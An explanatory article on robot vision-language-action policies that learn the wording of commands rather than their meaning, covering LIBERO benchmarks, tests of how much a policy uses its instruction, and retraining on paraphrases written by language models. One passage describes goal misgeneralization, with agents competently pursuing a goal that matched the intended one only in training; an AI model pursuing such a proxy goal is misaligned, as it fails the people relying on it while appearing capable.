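# Training Robots and Agents on Instructions Rewritten by Language Models

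## How a robot can learn the wording of a command instead of its meaning

Robots and software agents that follow commands in ordinary language mostly learn from examples, each of which pairs a recording of a task with a sentence that names the task. They can learn to associate the task with the wording of the sentence instead of its meaning, and nobody notices as long as users repeat the sentences from the training data. A robot that reliably puts a bowl on a stove when told "put the bowl on the stove" may fail when a user phrases the request differently.

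One remedy is instruction augmentation, in which a language model or a vision-language model (one trained on images and text, mostly from the web) writes or chooses new instructions to add to existing recordings. A related approach mixes image-and-text data from the web into the robot's training. More varied text can considerably raise success on reworded commands. It is harder to establish whether it also makes a robot act on a command's meaning or only enlarges the set of wordings the robot can handle.

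### Learning to act from recorded examples

A policy is the trained system that turns a robot's observations and an instruction into actions. Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing a task, usually by steering the robot remotely. Each moment of a demonstration includes an observation o (camera images, the position of the arm), the instruction ℓ and the action a that the person took. Training adjusts the policy π to minimize the average of L(π(o, ℓ), a) over all recorded moments, where L is a penalty that grows with the gap between the policy's action and the person's. This formula has no term for what the instruction means, so the instruction matters to training only as far as it helps predict the next action.

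Many current policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output robot actions and are usually built on a vision-language model. OpenVLA, for example, is a language model with seven billion parameters that emits actions as tokens from its own vocabulary. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from Nvidia, instead pass the output of a vision-language model to a separate network that generates the movements. The design is attractive because a model trained on much of the web has learned from text that uses "cooktop" and "hob" as well as "stove", and a robot might inherit that knowledge.

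A vision-language-action model (VLA) does not automatically inherit the language understanding of the model it is built on. To make a VLA work in a particular kitchen or laboratory, engineers fine-tune it, training it further on demonstrations from that place. These demonstrations are expensive to collect, so there are few of them. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on so little data can overfit the VLA to the phrasings in that data and erase some of what it learned in earlier training.

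### The LIBERO tasks

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the simulated table-top tasks in *LIBERO*, which most experiments on this problem now use, to study robots that learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They generated 130 tasks from sentence templates drawn from descriptions of everyday human activity, and supplied 50 demonstrations of each. A task counts as complete when the objects meet a formal condition, such as the bowl being on the plate, regardless of how the command is worded.

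Robot researchers now mostly use forty of these tasks. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) describes the standard arrangement as four suites of ten tasks, with 50 fixed starting states per task. In the Spatial suite, every command tells the robot to put a black bowl on a plate. The table holds two identical bowls, so the command specifies one by its location ("next to the ramekin"). In the Object suite, the robot puts a named item, such as the ketchup, into a basket. Tasks in the Long suite have several steps.

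The Goal suite matters most here because its ten tasks share one scene, with the same objects in the same places, and differ only in what the robot should do. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the ten commands, which include "put the bowl on the plate", "put the bowl on the stove", "turn on the stove", "put the wine bottle on the rack" and "push the plate to the front of the stove". A robot cannot tell from the picture which of the ten it should carry out. In the other suites it usually can, because the objects are usually arranged differently for each task. However, two of the Spatial tasks, one for the bowl on the stove and one for the bowl on the wooden cabinet, use the same scene.

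### Ten tasks, ten strings

Each task has a single command that never varies. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that developers fine-tune each released LIBERO policy on ten fixed commands and then test it on the same ten, character for character.

In the Goal suite, only one command ends in "plate", and only one contains both "bowl" and "stove". A policy could select the right task every time by checking for a handful of such features. It would not need to connect "stove" with the object on the table that has a burner, or to recognize that "on" describes a relation between two things. All the demonstrations of a task carry the same string, so any rule that distinguishes the ten strings gives the same imitation loss as a rule based on their meaning, even if more demonstrations are added under those strings.

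*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this using conditional entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. In fine-tuning data like LIBERO's, H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0, meaning that the instruction ℓ leaves almost no uncertainty about the task T. The paper contrasts two idealised policies. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, finds it in the current scene, and acts on it. A lookup policy finds the training instruction nearest to the one it was given and produces the movements that went with it, using camera input to adjust for small changes in position. Where both policies fit the demonstrations, training does not favour the grounded one.

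In an early experiment, a robot learned new tasks about as well from labels that didn't describe them as from real commands. Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded command with an encoding of a bare label such as "Task 5" and retrained the same learner. Its score for learning new tasks was 0.50 with the labels and 0.46 to 0.52 with three ordinary encodings of the real sentences, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggested that the sentence encodings had worked as bags of words that served only to tell one task from another. Their policies were small by present standards, and they ran this comparison only on the Long suite, where the scene itself helps to identify the task.

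A surface-keyed goal is one that a policy selects by features of the wording that happened to match the meaning in training. The lookup policy has surface-keyed goals if it judges "nearest" by shared words or sentence shape. If its internal representation places "cooktop" close to "stove", it will handle many rewordings and still be a lookup. A lookup policy can therefore pass a test that consists only of paraphrases.

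Goals tied to a command's wording are one form of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the coin was moved, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, but it often skipped the coin. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape defined the target. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any learning system and added the requirement that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get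 it to do the task. A robot that hears "cooktop" and neatly sets the bowl on the plate would fit this description, provided that it could put the bowl on the stove, but a robot that freezes above the table would not, because its skill has failed as well.

### What the robots do when they fail

There is good evidence that VLAs fail by competently performing a behaviour they learned in training when a command asks for something new, but weaker evidence that they do so when a command is only reworded. Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials of π0.5 with altered commands or scenes and labelled what the robot did. In 69% of them, it carried out a behaviour it had learned for a training task, and in only 4% did its movement become incoherent. When asked to put a plate on the cabinet, for instance, it could pick up the bowl cleanly and put that there instead. But most of these trials changed the action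 the robot had to perform, so they provide little evidence about how it responds to paraphrases.

For paraphrased commands, Kim and colleagues compared the arm's path in failed runs with its average path in successful runs. Depending on the policy, 80 to 96% of the failures strayed further from that average than any successful run did. They reasonably conclude that the policy had misidentified the task, but a large distance from the right path does not show whether the arm was heading for another goal it had been trained on or for no particular goal.

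Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, did record the destination, and their results differ from what a policy that responds only to wording would produce. They took the two Spatial tasks that share a scene and replaced the word for the stove or the cabinet with synonyms absent from the training instructions. GR00T N1.7 moved to the correct bowl in 237 of 250 runs on the stove task and 223 of 250 on the cabinet task. With made-up words instead of synonyms, it did so in 0 of 150 runs on the stove task and 4 of 150 on the cabinet task. The cabinet synonyms led to 81 failed runs, but the gripper approached the correct bowl in 54 of them and never went to the wrong one.

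So some knowledge of synonyms had survived fine-tuning and guided the choice of object, but the robot still had trouble finishing the task. Whether this result generalizes is doubtful. The experiment covers one policy and ten synonyms, and a third task from the same suite gave contrary evidence. In that task, the robot succeeded in 13% of runs with synonyms for "ramekin" and 71% with made-up words. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue more broadly that the policy usually still represents the correct task internally, but the part that generates actions mishandles it. If they are right, many of these robots behave as though they had learned only the wording of commands, even though they have learned more than that.

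### Two conditions for tracking meaning

Because the inner workings are in dispute, it helps to define the desired property by behaviour alone. A policy is meaning-tracking if it meets two conditions:

1. In the same scene, instructions that ask for the same thing produce equivalent behaviour.
2. In the same scene, instructions that ask for different things produce different behaviour.

Yin and Zhang call the first condition paraphrastic invariance. In the running example, it requires the robot to respond to "place the container on the cooktop", a paraphrase from Kim and colleagues, as it does to "put the bowl on the stove", although the two commands share only the words "the" and "on". The second condition requires the robot to put the bowl in a different place when told to "put the bowl on the plate". A robot that consistently swapped the plate and the stove would meet both conditions,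 so it must also be shown to succeed on the original commands.

Whether a paraphrase means the same thing as the original command depends on the scene. The table in the Goal suite also has a wine bottle on it, and a bottle is a container, so even this paraphrase is slightly less specific than the original. Any test of the first condition therefore relies on such judgements by the person or model that wrote the paraphrases.

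A policy can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a robot ignores language and always puts the bowl on the stove. It passes the first condition because rewording the stove command doesn't change its behaviour, but it fails the second because it does the same thing when the command mentions the plate. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a real policy, GR00T N1.7, in a scene where a humanoid robot must choose a tool and break blocks of ice. The policy succeeded in 77% of runs with the original command, 70% with a paraphrase, and 84% with the sentence "The weather is nice today". The paraphrase result alone would make the policy look fairly robust. Each training scene had only one task, so the policy could succeed without using the command.

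The opposite case is a policy tied to exact strings. It puts the bowl on the plate or on the stove depending on which of the two trained commands it receives, so it meets the second condition for those commands, but "place the container on the cooktop" doesn't match any command it was trained on. The original version of OpenVLA comes close to this. Li and colleagues found that on the Spatial suite it almost never completed a task when given another task's command, which shows that its behavior depended heavily on the text, yet a single rewording of the right command lowered its success rate by 38 percentage points.

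A paraphrase test alone therefore cannot distinguish a policy that follows meaning from one that has stopped using language. A policy that passes the second condition on the ten trained commands may still fail it on an eleventh. If the lookup policy recognized synonyms, it would pass both conditions inside the Goal suite but would reach for the bowl when given a new command to put the plate on the cabinet.

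### Four kinds of added data

Researchers have tried to close these gaps with four kinds of data. Rewritten instructions are new wordings that a language model produces from the old command without seeing the demonstration, and they bear directly on the first condition. Relabeled demonstrations carry new instructions that a model chose by looking at the recording. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* that one recording of a robot lifting the leftmost of three cans also shows how to pick up a coke can and how to start clearing a table. Counterfactual labels are instructions that call for a different action in the same scene, paired with that action, so that a policy that ignores the text can no longer fit its training data. Web data are images and text from outside robotics that developers mix into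 the training, hoping the policy will keep the knowledge of words and objects that its vision-language model began with.

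## Measuring whether a policy reads its instructions

How a policy already uses its commands determines which of these data it needs. If it acts on commands but fails on unfamiliar wordings, more wordings may help. If it ignores commands and works out the task from the camera image, more wordings will change nothing. Developers can tell which case applies before changing any data by running the policy with three kinds of command.

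### The three-condition test

The developer picks a set of starting states for each task and runs the policy from every one of them with:

1. the canonical instruction, which is the exact string that the task carries in the training data;
2. a paraphrase of that string;
3. a wrong instruction, which is the canonical instruction of a different task.

A run counts as a success only if the robot completes the original task, whichever instruction it received. For example, if the original task is to put the bowl on the stove and the robot gets the wrong instruction, "put the wine bottle on the rack", the run succeeds if the robot puts the bowl on the stove.

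Testing each kind of command from the same starting states keeps a few awkward object positions from favouring one kind. Li and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on 250 starting states per suite and took the wrong instruction from the task five places further down the suite's list. Yin and Zhang ran a smaller version on the Goal suite. They used ten starting states per task, one handwritten paraphrase, and the next task's command as the wrong instruction.

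Let C be the success rate with the canonical instruction, P the rate with a paraphrase and W the rate with a wrong instruction. Then:

paraphrase cost = P − C

language share = (C − W) / C

The paraphrase cost is in percentage points and is negative when rewording the command lowers success. The language share is the fraction of its success that the policy loses when the command is wrong.

For the original OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, Li and colleagues measured C = 85.6%, P = 47.6% and W = 2.4%. Paraphrasing the commands changed the success rate by 47.6 − 85.6 = −38.0 points. The language share is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%, so almost all of the policy's success depended on the command. Paraphrasing removed 38.0 of the 83.2 points that depended on the command, or 46%.

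Giving the policy a wrong instruction is a better test than deleting the command, because a wrong instruction is still a fluent sentence from the training data. A blank command is unlike anything in that data, and the policy may respond to it with some default movement. If that movement happens to complete the task, its success doesn't show that the policy ignores ordinary commands.

The language share is still only an upper limit on how much the policy needs the command, because a wrong instruction can mislead a policy that would have succeeded with none. A high share also doesn't show that the robot followed the wrong instruction, since it may have moved aimlessly. Checking this requires scoring the task named in the wrong instruction as well, and that task must be possible in the scene. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was always possible on Spatial and Goal, but four of the ten wrong instructions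 on Object named an item that wasn't there, and none of those on Long could be carried out.

Small differences may be noise. When Li and colleagues ran one policy twice from the same 500 starting states with the same commands, 4% of the runs ended differently. They calculated that they could not reliably detect a change of less than 2.6 points. Reproducing the published score first is also worthwhile, because a drop in success from paraphrasing is meaningless if the baseline is faulty. Their copy of OpenVLA initially succeeded in 30% of 20 runs on Spatial, against a published 85%, and gave no error message. The cause was a modified software library that let later words in the prompt influence how the model processed earlier ones.

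### Why robustness to rewording can be misleading

A low language share limits how large the paraphrase cost can be. Suppose that a paraphrase serves the policy at least as well as another task's command does, so that P ≥ W. Then:

C − P ≤ C − W = language share × C

Rewording a command can reduce only the part of the score that depends on the command. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts eight steps of movement at a time and also receives wrist-camera images and readings of the arm's position. On the Object suite, it succeeded in 98.0% of runs with the right command and 96.4% with the wrong one, because it nearly always fetched the item that belonged to the scene, whatever item the command named. Its language share is 2%, so a paraphrase could lower its success by at most 1.6 points. Li and colleagues measured a change of −1.6 points, which they could not distinguish from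 zero.

OpenVLA-OFT seems almost perfectly robust to rewording on Object because it hardly uses the text there. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* describes a similar problem more generally, in which high-scoring policies show "spurious invariance to semantic changes".

The limit depends on the assumption that P ≥ W, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A correct but unfamiliar phrase can disrupt a policy more than a meaningless one, as Kurihara and Sunamoto found with synonyms for "ramekin". Even so, a developer can use the language share to judge whether a small drop in success from paraphrasing is informative. The drop had to be small if the share is 2%, whereas a small drop at a share of 100% means the policy must have handled the rewording in some way.

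### Three policies on four suites

Li and colleagues applied the test to released versions of OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, without further training. Success rates are percentages, and drops in success are in percentage points.

| Policy | Suite | Right instruction | Wrong instruction | Language share | Paraphrase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6 | 2.4 | 97% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6 | 1.2 | 99% | −15.6 |
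| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0 | 0.0 | 100% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 55.0 | 0.0 | 100% | −19.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23% | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2% | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100% | −10.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0 | 87.0 | 8% | −3.0 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8 | 72.4 | 27% | −1.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0 | 32.0 | 67% | +1.0 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2 | 0.0 | 100% | −7.2 |
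| π0.5 | Long | 95.0 | 58.0 | 39% | −4.0 |

The same policy can depend entirely on its command in one suite and barely use it in another. OpenVLA-OFT's language share is 2% on Object and 100% on Goal, where only the command identifies the task. Averaging over the four suites hides this difference. On Long, OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's task in 87% of runs even though its command was for something that was not in the scene.

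The original OpenVLA depended on the command in every suite, even those where the picture would have been enough. It has the same underlying language model as OpenVLA-OFT and learned from the same demonstrations, but it lacks the wrist camera and the arm readings, so the comparison can't isolate why the two models differ.

For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the drop in success from paraphrasing was distinguishable from zero only on Goal. There, rewording removed 10% and 7%, respectively, of the success that depended on the command, compared with 48% for the original OpenVLA. The two newer policies therefore used the command on Goal and still handled most of these paraphrases. A policy can also rely heavily on the command without being sensitive to rewording. On Object, two thirds of π0.5's success depended on the command, yet rewording caused no distinguishable drop, perhaps because the paraphrases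 kept the names of the items.

The original OpenVLA was sensitive to the form of the sentence. On Spatial, replacing verbs and minor nouns with synonyms lowered its score by 14.8 points, adding typing errors and odd capitals lowered it by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0. Li and colleagues also found that the drop was smaller for paraphrases more similar to the training command (rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.47, depending on the measure of similarity), although differences between the types of rewording account for part of this. The drop was uncorrelated with whether a person judged that the two commands meant the same (a correlation of 0.00). A policy with surface-keyed goals would produce this pattern. For π0.5, neither similarity nor meaning predicted the drop.

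One of the researchers made those judgements of meaning, and decided that 78 of the 240 paraphrases changed the task, even though a language model had approved them all. That proportion is worryingly high, but excluding these paraphrases barely changed the results. On Goal, the drop in OpenVLA's score shrank from 36.8 points to 31.8, and the drop in OpenVLA-OFT's from 10.4 to 8.6.

### Which rewordings do most harm

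Li and colleagues told the language model that wrote their paraphrases to keep every object reference. For LIBERO-Para, a set of 4,092 rewordings of the ten Goal commands, Kim and colleagues changed the object names as well. A policy can't infer the task from the Goal scene, so it can't do well on LIBERO-Para by ignoring the text.

The rewordings vary along two axes. One is the name of the object, which can gain an extra word ("gas stove") or give way to either of two kinds of synonym ("cooktop", "cooker"). The other is the way of expressing the action, which has ten variants:

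- three change individual words, as in "fire up the stove";
- two change the sentence structure, as in "go to the stove and turn it on";
- five make the request less direct, from "I need the stove turned on" to the bare hint "the stove is still off".

The rewordings fall into 43 types: three reword only the object, ten reword only the action, and thirty combine the two. Most types have about 100 examples. A language model wrote the rewordings and checked them. Fifteen people then judged a sample of 205, and a majority accepted all but one as calling for the same behaviour as the original instruction. When Kim and colleagues required twelve of the fifteen to agree, 183 passed. The disputed ones were mostly indirect requests.

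All seven policies did worse on LIBERO-Para than on the original commands, by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 dropped the least, from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter dropped the most, from 98.2% to 46.3%, although their scores on the original commands were almost the same.

A plain success rate gives as much credit for coping with "carefully turn on the stove" as for coping with "Is the range hot yet?" Kim and colleagues therefore devised PRIDE, a score that gives more credit for more distant rewordings. It combines two measures of similarity. Keyword similarity compares the content words o₁ … oₙ of the original with the content words p₁ … pₘ of the paraphrase:

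S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ))

Here e(·) is a list of numbers with which a language model represents a word, and cos is near 1 when two words have similar representations. The formula finds the closest match in the paraphrase for each original word and averages the results. Structural similarity compares the grammatical trees T_O and T_P of the two sentences:

S_T = 1 − TED(T_O, T_P) / (|T_O| + |T_P|)

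TED is the smallest number of edits that turns one tree into the other, and |T| is the number of nodes in a tree. The distance between the two commands is then:

PD = 1 − (αS_K + (1 − α)S_T), with α = 0.5

A policy earns PD for a success and nothing for a failure. The published totals appear to divide the points earned by the highest possible score, which makes PRIDE a success rate weighted by difficulty. VLA-Adapter has a plain success rate of 46.3% but a PRIDE score of 36.1, so it succeeded more often on the easier rewordings. The gap is smaller for π0.5, which has a success rate of 71.4% and a PRIDE score of 65.4.

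For every policy, success dropped as the distance grew, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88 across the types of rewording. Individual distances are less reliable because they depend on an automatic parser. "Turn on the range" changes only one noun and keeps the same grammar, yet its structural distance is 0.38.

Renaming objects lowered success the most. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 90.0% of runs when the object kept its name and 41.7% when a synonym replaced it. Across the seven policies, this gap ranged from 19.8 to 51.0 points. Rewording the action mattered less unless it made the request indirect. Average success was 83% when the action wording stayed the same, 57 to 63% with a new sentence structure, and 48% with questions and hints. It was lowest, at 30%, when a hint was combined with an object synonym.

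Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the training commands, in which every object has a single name, and to the limited choice of actions. A robot can do little with a stove on a table except turn it on, so an unusual verb is less likely to cause an error than an unusual noun. The results for hints are harder to interpret than those for synonyms such as "cooktop", because people also disagreed about whether some indirect sentences were requests.

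Changes to the training set-up did not fix the problem. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites lost 32.4 points on the rewordings, compared with 33.2 for the version trained on Goal alone. Training on more tasks evidently doesn't help a model handle new wording if each task still comes with only one command. Kim and colleagues also tried to protect π0.5's knowledge of language by freezing its vision-language model and fine-tuning only the part that generates actions. This version did worse on the original commands (78.6%) and lost 39.5 points on the rewordings, compared with 26.2 for the ordinary version.

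The headline losses were measured on a fairly demanding set of rewordings, 72% of which change the wording of both the action and the object. Even so, LIBERO-Para can separate policies whose standard scores are close. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released policies, two of which also learn to predict video. All six scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on the standard LIBERO tasks, but between 51.2% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Para. Wang, Rao and colleagues consider only three of the six evaluations close enough to the official procedures to compare strictly. Among those three, the standard scores differed by 1.4 points and the LIBERO-Para scores by 23.1.

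### Why two other benchmarks seem to disagree

Two other variants of LIBERO have led to conflicting claims about language. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered seven aspects of the tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting and the commands. Li and colleagues report that Fei and Wang's team also deleted the command and concluded that fine-tuned VLAs "degenerate into vision-action models".

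This description fits OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, but it doesn't fit the original OpenVLA on any suite. It also cannot be true of the Goal suite, where all three policies that Li and colleagues tested scored zero when given a wrong instruction. Altered commands also lower success rates somewhat in LIBERO-Plus itself. When Wang and colleagues ran that part of the benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 86% of runs and FastWAM, which predicts video, in 67%, although both scored about 97% on the standard tasks. If these two policies had stopped using language altogether, new wording would not have affected them.

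The other benchmark is *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and later papers describe its findings in opposite ways. Li and colleagues cite it for a collapse in performance under minimal rewording, while Kim and colleagues list it among studies that found little real dependence on language. The confusion starts in the paper itself, where Zhou, Xu and colleagues write in the introduction that policies cannot follow slightly rephrased instructions, but report results that show almost no loss from rephrasing. On Goal, the success rate was 98% before and after rephrasing for the policy they call OpenVLA, 92% and 93% for π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), and 97% both times for π0.5. Results on the other suites are similar. The largest drop in the printed averages, from 98% to 90% for π0 on Object, seems to be an arithmetic error, since the ten task scores used to calculate the second figure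 average 97%.

Other changes caused the collapse to zero that made the paper well known. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects, success fell to zero or close to it in most cases. When they changed the task, for example by asking for a different object, it fell to 1% or less. The new tasks used only actions and objects from the training data. A lookup policy would fail them, but a new task may also require movements that the policy never learned, so these failures alone don't show that it ignores its instructions.

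Zhou and colleagues argue that policies are robust to rephrasing because they ignore the text. As evidence, they gave the robot "xxx" in place of the command to put the salad dressing in the basket, and it still completed the task. That task belongs to the Object suite, where Li and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs its command, so the result is little evidence about the Goal suite.

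The policy that Zhou and colleagues call "OpenVLA" was almost certainly OpenVLA-OFT, whose scores drop far less than the original OpenVLA's when instructions are reworded. They report scores of 93 to 99% on the unaltered suites, which match the published scores of OpenVLA-OFT, whereas the original OpenVLA scores between 54% and 88%.

Suite and policy explain much of the disagreement, but they can't explain why the same policies lost nothing on Goal in LIBERO-PRO and a good deal elsewhere. The remaining difference is probably how far each team's rewordings depart from the original:

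| Rewordings of the Goal commands | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 98% → 98% | 97% → 97% |
| Li and colleagues | 100% → 90% | 97% → 90% |
| Kim and colleagues | 98% → 65% | 98% → 71% |

Zhou and colleagues print an example that changes "pick up" to "grab" and "place" to "set" but keeps "salad dressing" and "basket". Li and colleagues also kept the object names but allowed the sentence structure to change, and Kim and colleagues replaced the object names. Both policies' performance fell further with each step away from the wording used in training.

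Mild paraphrases are a weak test of whether a policy follows meaning. Li and colleagues matched their own Goal paraphrases to the ten training commands by comparing three-letter sequences, and this method picked the right command for 93 to 100% of the paraphrases, depending on the type of rewording. A lookup policy that only compared spellings could therefore handle nearly all of them.

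## Rewriting the instructions and keeping the demonstrations

The simplest remedy for a policy that has learned ten fixed strings is to train it on more wordings of each command. A language model writes the new wordings and pairs them with the existing demonstrations, so nobody has to record new ones. Larger robot datasets could also benefit from more varied commands. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) examines commands from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot recordings from many laboratories, and notes that the documentation emphasizes the range of objects, scenes and robots but rarely discusses wording.

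Text-only rewording lowered success in Xiao and colleagues' early experiments, but several 2026 experiments that compared training with and without paraphrases showed gains from paraphrasing, some very large.

### The procedure

Li and colleagues published their prompts and settings along with their results, so their version for LIBERO shows each step:

1. **Write candidates.** A language model (Claude Opus 5) receives a canonical instruction and returns ten rewordings of a given type, such as synonyms only or a new sentence structure. It must keep every object, attribute, spatial relation and goal, and it must leave vague whatever the original left vague.
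2. **Judge them.** A second model (Claude Sonnet 5) sees only the original and one candidate. It accepts the candidate if a competent robot would have to do exactly the same thing in every situation.
3. **Apply a similarity threshold.** A smaller model represents each sentence as a list of numbers (an embedding). The program drops any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.55.
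4. **Pick a varied subset.** The program keeps seven candidates of each type, choosing them to be as far apart as possible in the same embedding.
5. **Train.** Whenever training draws an example from the demonstrations, the program swaps its command for a random paraphrase of the same task. The images and actions stay as they were.
6. **Train a matched control.** A second copy of the policy goes through identical training with the original strings.

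The control is easy to leave out, but it is needed because any extra training changes a policy. Without it, a developer can't tell whether the paraphrases or the additional training steps reduced the drop in performance on paraphrased instructions.

The two filters rejected 118 of the 2,000 candidate instructions for the 40 LIBERO tasks, and the judge made 115 of those rejections. It rejected a candidate that told the robot to "drop" an object instead of placing it, although its similarity to the original instruction was 0.93. A threshold on embedding similarity is evidently poor at catching small changes of meaning, at least when it is as low as 0.55. Writing and judging the whole collection cost $7.25.

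### What the new loss requires

Suppose that each task has K paraphrases, ℓ₁ to ℓ_K, in place of its single instruction ℓ. At each recorded moment, the imitation loss L(π(o, ℓ), a) then becomes:

(1/K) Σₖ L(π(o, ℓₖ), a)

Drawing one paraphrase at random for each training example gives the same result on average and costs no more than ordinary training.

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive this loss from the idea that a command is one noisy expression of an intent z. The policy should depend on the intent, so its action probabilities should be averaged over all the ways of expressing it:

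p(a | o, z) = ∫ p(a | o, ℓ) p(ℓ | z) dℓ

Nobody can compute this integral, so the language model's paraphrases serve as an approximate sample from p(ℓ | z), the distribution of things people might say given z. The quality of the approximation depends on how closely the paraphrases match the way people talk to robots.

The effect of the loss is easiest to see when L is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Write xₖ for the action that the policy produces under paraphrase ℓₖ, and x̄ for the average of these actions. Then:

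(1/K) Σₖ ‖xₖ − a‖² = ‖x̄ − a‖² + (1/K) Σₖ ‖xₖ − x̄‖²

The first term on the right is small when the average action is correct, and the second is small when the policy produces the same action under every wording. For the sampled wordings and recorded observations, training on paraphrases therefore enforces the first condition for tracking meaning, which is that equivalent instructions produce equivalent behaviour.

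The training loss doesn't constrain how the policy responds to wordings outside the training data. A policy that merely looks up the twenty-one wordings for each task can fit the data as well as one that has learned what they mean, because each wording still identifies its task. The response to a twenty-second wording depends on what the policy's vision-language model had already learned and on which of many possible solutions training finds. Paraphrases may still help, because a crude rule such as "the command ends in 'plate'" fails once some of them put "plate" at the beginning, though the policy can replace that rule with several other crude ones.

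The loss also doesn't help with the second condition, which concerns instructions that ask for different things. In the Goal suite, a policy already has to use the instruction to fit the demonstrations. In the Object suite, it can minimize the loss using the picture alone, and varied wording makes the instruction harder to use than the picture.

### Retraining OpenVLA

Before any retraining, OpenVLA predicted the recorded actions far better with the original instruction than with a paraphrase. On the same images and actions, Li and colleagues measured a training loss of 0.0002 with the original wording and 2.68 with the paraphrase. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 99.98% and 7% for the recorded action value.

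They retrained the released Spatial version of OpenVLA on its own 432 demonstrations, using 210 phrasings of the ten commands: seven free rephrasings, seven synonym substitutions and seven structural rewrites for each. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training ran for 2,000 steps of eight examples each, less than a third of one pass through the data, and took about 23 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. They then repeated the experiment with a second random seed, on the Goal suite, and with OpenVLA-OFT.

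In the table, success rates are percentages and the paraphrase cost is in percentage points. "Withheld" paraphrases are more conversational, with polite phrases and filler openings, and no version was trained on them.

| Policy and suite | Training | Original command | Paraphrase | Withheld | Paraphrase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | none added | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | −38.0 |
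| | paraphrases, seed 1 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | +2.0 |
| | paraphrases, seed 2 | 83.2 | 81.2 | 84.0 | −2.0 |
| | control, seed 1 | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | −32.0 |
| | control, seed 2 | 80.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | none added | 76.0 | 39.2 | – | −36.8 |
| | paraphrases | 78.4 | 74.4 | – | −4.0 |
| | control | 78.0 | 34.4 | – | −43.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | none added | 100.0 | 89.6 | 92.0 | −10.4 |
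| | paraphrases | 96.8 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| | control | 97.2 | 87.2 | 90.0 | −10.0 |

Paraphrase training almost eliminated the drop in performance on paraphrased instructions in all three settings. The controls still showed the drop, so the extra training steps can't explain the improvement. With OpenVLA on Goal, the control did slightly worse on paraphrases than the policy without extra training, although the difference could be noise.

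The retrained policy still used its commands, so it did not become robust to rewording in the easiest way, by ignoring them. On Spatial, it succeeded 2.8% of the time with a wrong instruction, compared with 2.4% before retraining, which leaves its language share at 97%. On Goal, both OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT still scored zero with a wrong instruction after retraining.

The paraphrases in the fourth column came from the training pool, so success on them shows only that the policy had learned the wordings it was trained on. The withheld register is a fairer test, and OpenVLA did just as well on it. But the withheld register differs less from the training pool than its name suggests. The same language model wrote both, and Li and colleagues' examples for one task include a training paraphrase and a withheld one that both begin "the plate is where". The untouched policy also scored ten points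 higher on the withheld wordings than on the free rephrasings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that phrasings written by people would be a stronger test, but they did not collect any.

Typing errors and odd capitals, which were absent from the training pool, lowered the retrained policy's performance by 6.8 points, compared with 28.8 before retraining. This was the largest remaining drop among the five types of rewording. Its uncertainty interval runs from 0.4 to 13.2 points, but the drop is not distinguishable from zero after correcting for five comparisons. New sentence structures lowered performance by 48.0 points before retraining and by 2.4 points afterward.

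A larger gap is that none of these paraphrases was meant to rename an object, which was the change that did the most harm in LIBERO-Para. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a policy retrained this way would recognize the "cooktop".

### Do other policies gain as much?

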